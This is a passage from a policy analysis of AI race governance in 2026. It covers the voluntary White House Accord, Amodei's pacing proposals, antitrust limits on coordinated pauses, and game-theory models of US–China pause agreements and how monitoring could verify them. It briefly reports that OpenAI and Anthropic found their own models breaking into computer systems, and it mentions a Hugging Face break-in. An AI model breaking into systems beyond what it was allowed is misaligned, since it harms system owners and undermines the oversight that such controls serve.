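Blocking a release hurts a company's sales, which makes racing carelessly less profitable. But during takeoff, a company's most important use of a new model may be to build the next one. A company barred from selling a model might still use it internally, so a rule that applies only to releases could fail to cover the fastest and most dangerous part of the race.

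#### The federal government's voluntary approach

Several federal proposals appeared at about the same time. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the day after a White House executive order on AI security (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). The order set up a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Representatives Obernolte and Trahan also had a bipartisan draft law, the Great American AI Act.

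On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to have internal controls to monitor its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The controls should also stop models from breaking into computer systems, a fault that OpenAI and Anthropic had found in their own models that summer.

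Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* explains. It also doesn't cover Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting without signing.

The Accord's first deadlines came in December. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are also to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees review compliance by then.

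Gan argues that the Accord will not slow the race, because each company will have as much to gain from speed as before. The Accord's audits could still make AI safer by finding faults or by pushing companies to do more safety work. In the model, however, the risk is still above 50 per cent while the companies race, even with the large increase in safety research described above.

#### Limits that affect speed

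A safety case with a risk ceiling, as the AI Futures Project proposes, slows a company down only when its work is too dangerous. A company that makes its systems safer can move faster than a careless competitor, so it has a competitive reason to invest in safety. The weakness is that assessors would have to tell acceptable from unacceptable risk in systems that nobody fully understands, while companies with billions of dollars at stake disputed the estimates.

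A limit on research compute requires less judgement about danger, but it applies equally to careful and careless companies. Inspectors would also have to decide which computing counts as capability research. A company might describe an experiment as product development, or collect useful training data from models that are supposedly serving customers. Better methods would let companies make more progress with the same chips, so the government would have to lower the limit from time to time.

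A compute limit and a risk ceiling could work together. The limit could keep the total delay within the usable lead, and the ceiling could stop a company whose systems are clearly unsafe. The government would have to decide in advance what to do if the ceiling required a longer stop than the lead allowed.

### Amodei's first two steps

Amodei's September essay proposes a three-step plan that ends with coordination with authoritarian governments. In the first step, every leading company hosts a standing team of embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

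Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally and called on governments to require it of other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would match it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, publicly agreed with Amodei without promising to let evaluators in.

METR and Redwood Research have since examined some of the two companies' incidents and defences. Those reviews gave outsiders useful access, but Amodei's proposal is broader because the evaluators would stay and see routine decisions as well as failures. The auditors that the Accord's signatories are due to hire might do similar work, or much less, since a company could satisfy the Accord with an occasional review of its controls.

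As Fudenberg and Koh suggest, embedded evaluators could help with pacing by showing others whether a company is really holding back. The evaluators don't slow anyone down themselves, and they can show restraint to others only if they are free to publish enough of what they find. A company that chooses and pays its own evaluators also has some power over them.

Amodei's second step is for companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". The companies have made less headway with this. The Accord's signatories promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, but the Accord does not limit the rate of progress. Amodei admits that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

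### What antitrust law allows

The legal problem is American antitrust law, which exists to stop competitors from working together against their customers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal *per se*, which usually means condemning them without considering their benefits. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

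An agreement to delay AI models could look like a limit on output under antitrust law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies that law to four ways of arranging a pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. A company that pauses without an open or implied agreement probably breaks no law. A contract in which competitors promise to pause when a model fails a safety test carries a considerable risk of being illegal *per se*.

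Companies could instead make separate agreements with the same auditor, each promising to pause if any company's model fails. These agreements are also risky, because one company's failed test would limit its competitors' output. A court might apply the rule of reason if the tests were independent and had fixed standards. If a law requires the pause, companies that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

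The shared capability limit that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November would therefore be legally risky as a contract between companies, but lawful as a government requirement. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful project that is close to building AGI and to start assisting it. Felstead thinks that keeping this promise could amount to an illegal agreement, because the other project would presumably have to consent to the help.

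Companies have more freedom to cooperate on safety research. They can probably test each other's models, share incident reports and develop common safety tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Sharing release dates or pricing plans is legally riskier, because competitors could use them to coordinate business decisions. Gan notes that the regular meetings under the Accord may also raise antitrust concerns.

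#### Slowing down without an agreement

Antitrust law leaves some room for the kind of pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe, because the threat of a renewed race can sustain it without a contract. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat such unspoken coordination by itself as a violation of Section 1.

If Anthropic announces a delay and OpenAI independently decides to delay as well, that is probably legal. Public reports from embedded evaluators could help each company check that the other's delay was real. But if executives first met privately to discuss how long they would both wait, a court might conclude that they had made an agreement.

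This kind of pacing is fragile with more than two companies, since any one of them can end it. It would also be hard to sustain when OpenAI or Anthropic could gain billions of dollars by releasing a better model first.

#### What a waiver or a statute would change

The quickest form of legal help is a statement from the government. A company can ask the Department of Justice how it would respond to a planned collaboration. The department and the Federal Trade Commission could also issue guidelines on safety work, to replace the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. But a promise by these agencies not to sue would not bind states or private plaintiffs, and private plaintiffs bring most antitrust cases. A later administration could also reverse the agencies' position.

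Congress could offer stronger protection by amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The law already requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. It also limits damages to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount, for companies that notify the government. However, these protections don't cover restrictions on output. Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review.

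Another draft, from the Law Reform Institute, copies an exemption that lets companies share information about cyber threats. The draft would protect the exchange of information or assistance meant to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Companies could more freely warn each other about dangerous models, but the wording does not clearly cover a promise to stop building them.

These changes would only permit companies to cooperate. A company could still refuse to join, or leave when it saw a chance to get ahead. The buffer argument works only if every company with a realistic chance of taking the lead slows down, so a law requiring pacing is more important than an antitrust waiver. Such a law would also solve the antitrust problem. A waiver would be more useful as a temporary measure while Congress was deciding, provided all the leading companies wanted to take part.

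### Who gains from the rules

#### The suspicion of capture

Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to benefit itself. The accusation is plausible on its face, since a company that is good at passing safety tests has an obvious interest in making its competitors take them. Anthropic also published its own legislative proposal in June and said it would spend substantial money supporting it.

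Gan's model gives the critics another reason for concern, because its common rule maximises the companies' combined payoff, as a cartel would try to do. That payoff leaves out customers, who would have to wait years for better AI, and the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the companies. The public might therefore want a faster or slower pace than the companies would choose together, so a government should not let them set the pace themselves.

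Bueno de Mesquita offers a more generous explanation of why companies ask for regulation. A common rule relieves them of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with competitors, so a call for regulation can be both sincere and self-interested. But a company trying to capture its regulator would make the same request, so the request does not show that any particular company is sincere.

It is better to judge a rule by its contents than by its supporters' motives. A rule that restricted prices or sales would protect the companies' profits without obviously making AI safer. Amodei's testing proposal would let the government block Anthropic's own releases, which could cost the company a great deal. The proposal also limits that power to four kinds of danger and calls for protection against political favouritism. Even so, Anthropic should not write the tests or choose the people who run them.

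#### Companies that check themselves

According to Crowell & Moring, Trump described the Accord as corporate "self-policing", which is also the main complaint against it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The Accord has no penalties, and companies do not have to publish their audit results. A company could choose a lenient auditor and ignore its findings without legal consequences.

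Defenders of the Accord can reply that it creates institutions that a law could use later. A company that already has an auditor and an oversight committee could adapt quickly if Congress made them compulsory, and the Accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law. The voluntary rules also took only weeks to agree on, which matters when takeoff may already have begun.

This is a good defence of the Accord as a temporary measure, but not a good reason to rely on it for pacing, because the company with the most to gain from speed is the most likely to ignore a voluntary limit. Making the current Accord compulsory would not fix that, since a company could comply fully and still race.

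#### Protecting the companies already ahead

Common rules can also protect large companies from competition by small ones. The $25 million of safety testing in Scott Alexander's example is trivial beside a $25 billion training run, but it would add 10 per cent to the cost of a $250 million one. Rules that apply only above a certain amount of compute, as Amodei proposes, avoid most of this burden, because a small company would face it only when it tried to build a model large enough to compete at the frontier.

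The form of a speed limit also affects who benefits. If every company may use the same percentage of its compute for capability research, the company with the most chips keeps its advantage. Allowing every company the same number of chips would be fairer to newcomers, because smaller companies could catch up. But it might also bring more companies close to the lead, which would make cheating more tempting and give inspectors more companies to watch.

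Secret rules make entrenchment worse. In August 2026 the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about how it would regulate the most advanced models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy that the government was not publishing its rules. A company that helped shape the rules can prepare for them, while a newcomer has to guess. The government may need to keep some test questions secret so that developers can't train their models to pass, but it could still publish which models it will test and what happens if they fail.

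## How the rival and domestic politics respond

The buffer argument depends on political choices in both Beijing and Washington. A law that slowed every American AI company would stop them racing one another, but it would not bind China, which could speed up, attack, negotiate or slow down too. The American government would also have to want such a law and accept a smaller lead over China than it could have had.

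### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to work out when two rival states would stop developing superintelligence. Most of them work at KU Leuven in Belgium. Two have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

Each state in the model chooses once, either to race or to pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which would be a disaster for both. A state that pauses and still wins keeps control. The choice depends on four quantities:

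- the capability gap, Δ, between the leader and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, *W*, from 0 (coming second is as good as coming first) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- the cost of losing control, *C*, measured against the value of a safe win
- the uncertainty, σ, about whether superintelligence is possible and how much capability it takes

*W* works much like enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In their model, a disaster is never worse than the most feared defeat, but here it can be many times worse.

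Four outcomes are possible. In Safe Harmony, both states pause because neither thinks racing is worth the risk. In Preemption, both race, even if they expect it to end badly. In Trust, each will pause if it is sure the other will, and race if it isn't. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

Subversion is the outcome that the buffer argument has to worry about. Let *P* be the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, which is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), and let *B* = 0.15/σ. The leader will pause even if the laggard races when

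*C* ≥ 5.67*W*(e^*B* − 1)(1 − *P*) − 1.

The laggard will join a pause only when

*C* ≥ 6.67*W*(1 − e^(−*B*))*P* − 1.

The table applies these formulas with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. A state that races while the other pauses gains 0.15 units of capability on the other, so a laggard that is 0.15 behind and races alone has an even chance of winning.

| Capability gap | Leader pauses alone if *C* is at least | Laggard joins a pause if *C* is at least | Laggard's chance of winning if it races alone |
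|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 62% |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 38% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 4.1 | 8% |

At a gap of 0.1, Subversion can't happen, because any cost high enough to make the leader pause alone would make the laggard pause too. At 0.2, it happens whenever the cost is between 1.4 and 3.6.

Subversion ends and both sides pause once the laggard is afraid enough of losing control. It takes less fear to reach this point if coming second is less disastrous. At a gap of 0.2, lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 reduces the laggard's threshold from 3.6 to 2.2.

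A wider gap makes the laggard less willing to pause, because a laggard far behind would rarely win without racing. One close behind might win without racing, so racing adds danger to victories it could have had anyway.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, applies this model to Amodei's September essay. It calls the essay a "Subversion document" because Amodei expects China to keep racing and wants chip controls to stop it from overtaking. It argues that Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see catastrophe as more damaging, "not when its chip supply falls". The formulas support that claim, but they also show that chip controls can reduce the risk. If the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.4, the chance that the laggard wins and then loses control falls from about 6 per cent to 1 per cent, compared with a 15 per cent chance of disaster if both states race. The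 leader can therefore make the world safer even if the laggard never pauses, provided the gap is wide enough.

The model can't give that width in months. It also assumes that both states consider losing control equally bad and that the race ends with the first winner, though the loser might go on to build its own system.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, an international declaration and the creation of AI safety institutes. Much of this evidence is American or British. Since the laggard's fears end Subversion, evidence about China's leaders would be more useful.

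### Is China racing for the same prize?

Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* associates American policymakers and think tanks in particular with the belief that the first country to reach AGI wins.

Some Chinese companies want superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to reach it, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. But this doesn't show that the Chinese government shares that goal. Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to help Chinese chipmakers, whereas a government that expected a decisive contest within two or three years would have had a strong reason to allow the imports. The restriction is only indirect evidence, since Beijing may have considered dependence on American chips a greater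 danger than a temporary shortage.

The two countries may also want different things from AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, notes that one country could have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. If China's leaders mainly want to lead in using AI, they have less reason to speed up when America slows down, and the buffer is safer than Amodei fears. They could change their minds if America openly tried to dominate the world through AI.

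The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called Amodei's September essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This is a newspaper's comment rather than a government decision, but it shows how easily China can portray a plan that combines restraint with chip controls as a way to keep the country down.

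### Fear in Beijing

Chip controls may make China more afraid of losing, and so less willing to cooperate. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, on what Beijing might do if it believed American companies were close to AGI. It could act against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. Beijing could see America's safety buffer as "a closing window" in which to act.

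Rendall and colleagues explain why a nuclear power might feel this way. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find and destroy a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that no missile could get through. Either would leave the country unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such systems. But even a mistaken fear of a first strike can make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

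In the Leuven model, this fear raises *W*. Suppose chip controls widen the gap from 0.2 to 0.4 and convince China that the winner will take everything, which raises *W* from 0.7 to 1. China would then be less likely to win, but it would join a pause only if it put the harm from losing control at 4.1 or more, compared with 2.2 before.

Supporters of the chip controls reply that engagement works best from a large lead. Anthropic wants democracies to stay ahead partly so that they can shape the rules and norms for AI. Aschenbrenner expects China to negotiate once it sees that it can't win. This view has some support, because China agreed in September 2026 to talk about AI safety after four years of controls.

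But China would need to gain something from a deal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei urged the United States to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". That rules out loosening the controls, which is probably the concession China would value most. Aschenbrenner's offer of non-interference and a share of AI's benefits would give China's leaders a better reason to accept second place, if they believed it.

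### Keeping the lead for dominance

A government could keep all the time that the controls gain and use none of it for safety. Amodei can decide what Anthropic does with its lead, but he can't make promises for the United States.

In 2026, American officials talked about winning the AI race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States would stay ahead of China and everyone else. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express. Both statements imply a *W* close to 1, the value that leaves the least room for agreement.

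The heads of several rival companies backed Amodei's September essay, but within three days Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". He later signed the White House Accord, which contains no limit on speed. Congress took up three export-control bills in December, none of which requires American companies to slow down.

Some uses of the technology also make the safety motive harder to believe abroad. In June, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. The same month, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. A Chinese official who read those reports would have little reason to think America was saving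 its lead for alignment research.

The best reply is that governments change their minds, and a later one can spend the lead only if this one has kept it. There is also some pressure for a change. Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for that position, but the result suggests that a president who slowed AI down would not be defying the public. According to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed the July letter asking the US government to prepare for pacing AI development through international coordination.

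Elections discourage governments from spending a lead on safety. Roussel and colleagues note that a party trying to keep the presidency has reasons to make short-term decisions that hurt the country later. Voters would notice slower growth or delayed products before the next election, but not a catastrophe that the delay had prevented.

The dominance objection is largely correct about American policy in 2026. The government was protecting a lead without any plan to spend it on safety. The buffer argument could still be good advice, but nobody should count its safety benefits until a government commits to spending a stated part of the lead that way.

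### Slowing down as a gift to China

Many American opponents of a slowdown think China would win. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, as saying that a unilateral ban on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

Amodei accepts this objection and would have democracies slow down by no more than their lead. Astral Codex Ten adds that America's advantage in compute was still growing. The objection therefore rules out an open-ended American halt, but not a delay no longer than the lead.

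In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds a foreign follower to the takeoff model to test different kinds of delay. The follower starts six months behind, always runs at full speed and learns about safety half as fast as the leader. At first, 81 per cent of its progress comes from copying, much more than the 47 per cent inferred earlier from Parrack's estimate. Neither figure is a measurement. The follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely.

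The table gives the chance that either country causes a catastrophe, assuming that the danger ends when the first one completes its takeoff.

| What the leader does while the follower races | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Runs at full speed | 80% |
| Slows whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% |
| Lets its researchers use only older models | 87% |
| Puts 0.85% of its compute into capability research | 72% |
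| Puts 2.5% into capability research | 57% |
| Puts 5% into capability research and 25% into safety | 41% |
| Pauses for 12 months at the start, then runs at full speed | 29% |

The risk ceiling makes the leader's own systems safer. Without a follower, it would lower the risk from 75 to 65 per cent. But it slows the leader mainly towards the end of takeoff, when AI is most dangerous, so a careless rival can catch up then. Such a ceiling could make the world less safe unless it also bound China.

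A very slow pace has a similar problem. When Gan considered American companies alone, the shared rule that looked best gave 0.06 per cent of compute to capability research. That rule would let the follower overtake in less than 14 months. At 0.85 per cent, the leader would just finish first, but takeoff would last almost four years, and the follower's systems would grow more dangerous throughout. Even at 2.5 per cent, more than half of the remaining risk comes from the follower.

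An early pause works best, as in the earlier calculations on when to spend a lead. It lowers the risk further here because the leader moves its research compute into safety during the pause. But a 12-month pause lasts as long as the follower needs to catch up. A leader that kept some months in reserve for theft or a surprise advance would have to end the pause sooner and accept a higher risk.

### Amodei's third step

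Amodei's September essay also proposes, as its third step, that the United States and other democracies coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". According to The New Indian Express, he describes four levels of coordination with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

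A ban on AI-assisted bioweapons requires the least sacrifice from either country, because both can comply without giving up their place in the race. A speed limit on AI development requires much more, and each government would want proof that the other was obeying it.

Amodei's model for the speed limit is SALT, the American and Soviet talks that led to limits on nuclear missiles in the 1970s. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can be used to count missiles but not to measure how fast AI is improving. From the outside, a data centre that is training its own successor looks the same as one that is answering users' questions. The piece also cites the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but allowed tests underground.

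Limits on the inputs to AI research are easier to check, because inspectors can count chips, audit data centres and read training records. But inputs are only a rough guide to how fast AI advances when methods keep improving, and Amodei concedes that a country could game the limits.

Inspectors would have to test each new internal model to measure speed directly, and a developer could hide its progress by giving them a weaker one. A full pause might be easier to verify than a speed limit, even though it is more restrictive, because any large training run would break the agreement. With a speed limit, inspectors who found a large run would still have to decide whether it exceeded the limit.

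Inspectors checking a country's compliance would learn a great deal about how it builds AI. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can also threaten a country's security. This problem would be especially serious for AI, since the methods inspectors saw could help their own country catch up.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the closest precedent may be START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals under detailed verification rules. Verification alone did not make such treaties last, as Russia later suspended its participation in a successor treaty and accused the United States of breaking it.

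In his November essay, Amodei also proposed speed limits as part of American law. If embedded evaluators in the United States could show how to measure self-improvement, the country would have a tested method to offer China. Without one, there is no agreed way to tell compliance from cheating at the third level.

### Why an agreement can run out

Gan's main result is that an agreement to pause becomes harder to keep over time, even if nobody cheats. Both countries stop capability research, but their stocks of chips keep growing. If the follower starts a secret programme later in the pause, it has more compute and reaches the leader's frozen level sooner. Catching up would take 12 months if the programme began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after one year, and 5.7 months if it began after two. The later it begins, the less time the leader has to discover it and respond.

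The agreement has to make cheating unprofitable at a price that both countries will pay. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, a race is worth 1, and successful cheating is worth 3.2. A cheat who is caught in time gets the value of a race. Cheating stops paying if the chance of being caught is at least

(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1) = 32 per cent.

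If monitors discover a secret programme at a rate of *m* per month and have *w* months to do so, the chance of catching it is 1 − e^(−*mw*). As *w* shrinks, *m* has to rise to keep that chance the same, and more intensive monitoring costs more. In the example, the cost exceeds the benefit of cooperating once *w* falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
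|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |

Gan chose the values and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The example also sets a low standard for monitoring. A 32 per cent chance of discovery may be enough to deter a government, but a secret programme that went ahead anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To reduce that success rate to 10 per cent, the countries would need about six times as much monitoring at the start, which would cost more than the agreement is worth to them.

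The values also understate the danger in Gan's own takeoff scenario, where a race at the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent risk. At that level, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, and after about six months the threat becomes credible. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

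The clock still matters in practice because the AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, far longer than any of these dates allows. Much cheaper monitoring would help. So would a freeze on each side's stock of chips, because the model's clock runs only while compute grows.

### The buffer and a mutual slowdown

A buffer requires a protected lead and a government willing to use it. A mutual slowdown requires the rival's consent and a way to detect cheating, but neither side has to be ahead. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause lowers the risk to 27 per cent if both countries pause and to 29 per cent if only the leader does. The advantage of an agreement is that it can last longer. A joint pause lowers the risk to 7 per cent if it lasts 24 months and to 2.3 per cent if it lasts 36.

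Those figures again assume that the first country to finish its takeoff ends the danger from both. If the follower continues its takeoff afterwards, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause is 79 per cent. An agreement therefore has to cover how each country behaves after the pause as well as during it.

A lead can help sustain an agreement because it gives the leader time to react to cheating. If the follower in Gan's example had as much compute as the leader, it could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and the two countries could not sustain a deal at the original monitoring cost. This is the best evidence for the claim that engagement works better from a large lead. Halving the follower's copying rate would give the leader almost three more months to respond, so better security against theft and distillation can support both a buffer and an agreement.

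But a lead also gives the follower less to lose from breaking a deal, because the deal confirms its weaker position. If the leader expects to end up with 55 per cent of strategic control instead of half, the agreement can hold only until month 10.8. At 60 per cent, it lasts less than three months. The leader could offset this by offering the follower a larger share of AI's benefits than it could expect to win in a race.

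Spending the buffer before the talks can also weaken an agreement. But Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the United States should spend it first. He thinks that reaching very low risk would take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead allows. He wants an immediate pause in AI research to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, followed by a determined attempt at a deal. He would fall back on developing AI as slowly as possible without losing only if China insisted on racing.

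Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", and by Gan's numbers, a unilateral pause would leave little time for negotiations. If the leader pauses alone, the follower's 12-month catch-up time shrinks by a month every month. After about five months, it drops below the 6.9 months that the agreement needs. Lifland's negotiators would have to finish by then or find a cheaper way to monitor the deal. Halving the monitoring cost would give them about eight and a half months. Both deadlines would be short for an arms-control treaty, so the United States would do well to prepare the terms and the monitoring before it paused.

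### The US–China dialogue

The two governments have at least begun to talk. After a September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the reporting channel and the White House's encouragement of further cooperation.

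A hotline could affect the race even though it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI. In the Leuven model, Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of losing control, and detailed reports of incidents like the Hugging Face break-in might make Chinese officials more afraid. But they would have to believe the reports, and they could easily dismiss an American warning about the dangers of AI as a trick while America is trying to stay ahead.

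IFP recommends that the United States use the dialogue to write joint guidelines with China on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop the technical means of verification together. Neither government would have to slow down to do this work, and it would save time later. In Gan's example, if the leader needs one month to restart its research after catching a secret programme, the agreement can hold only until month 14.8 instead of month 18.9. If it needs two months, the limit falls to month 10.9.
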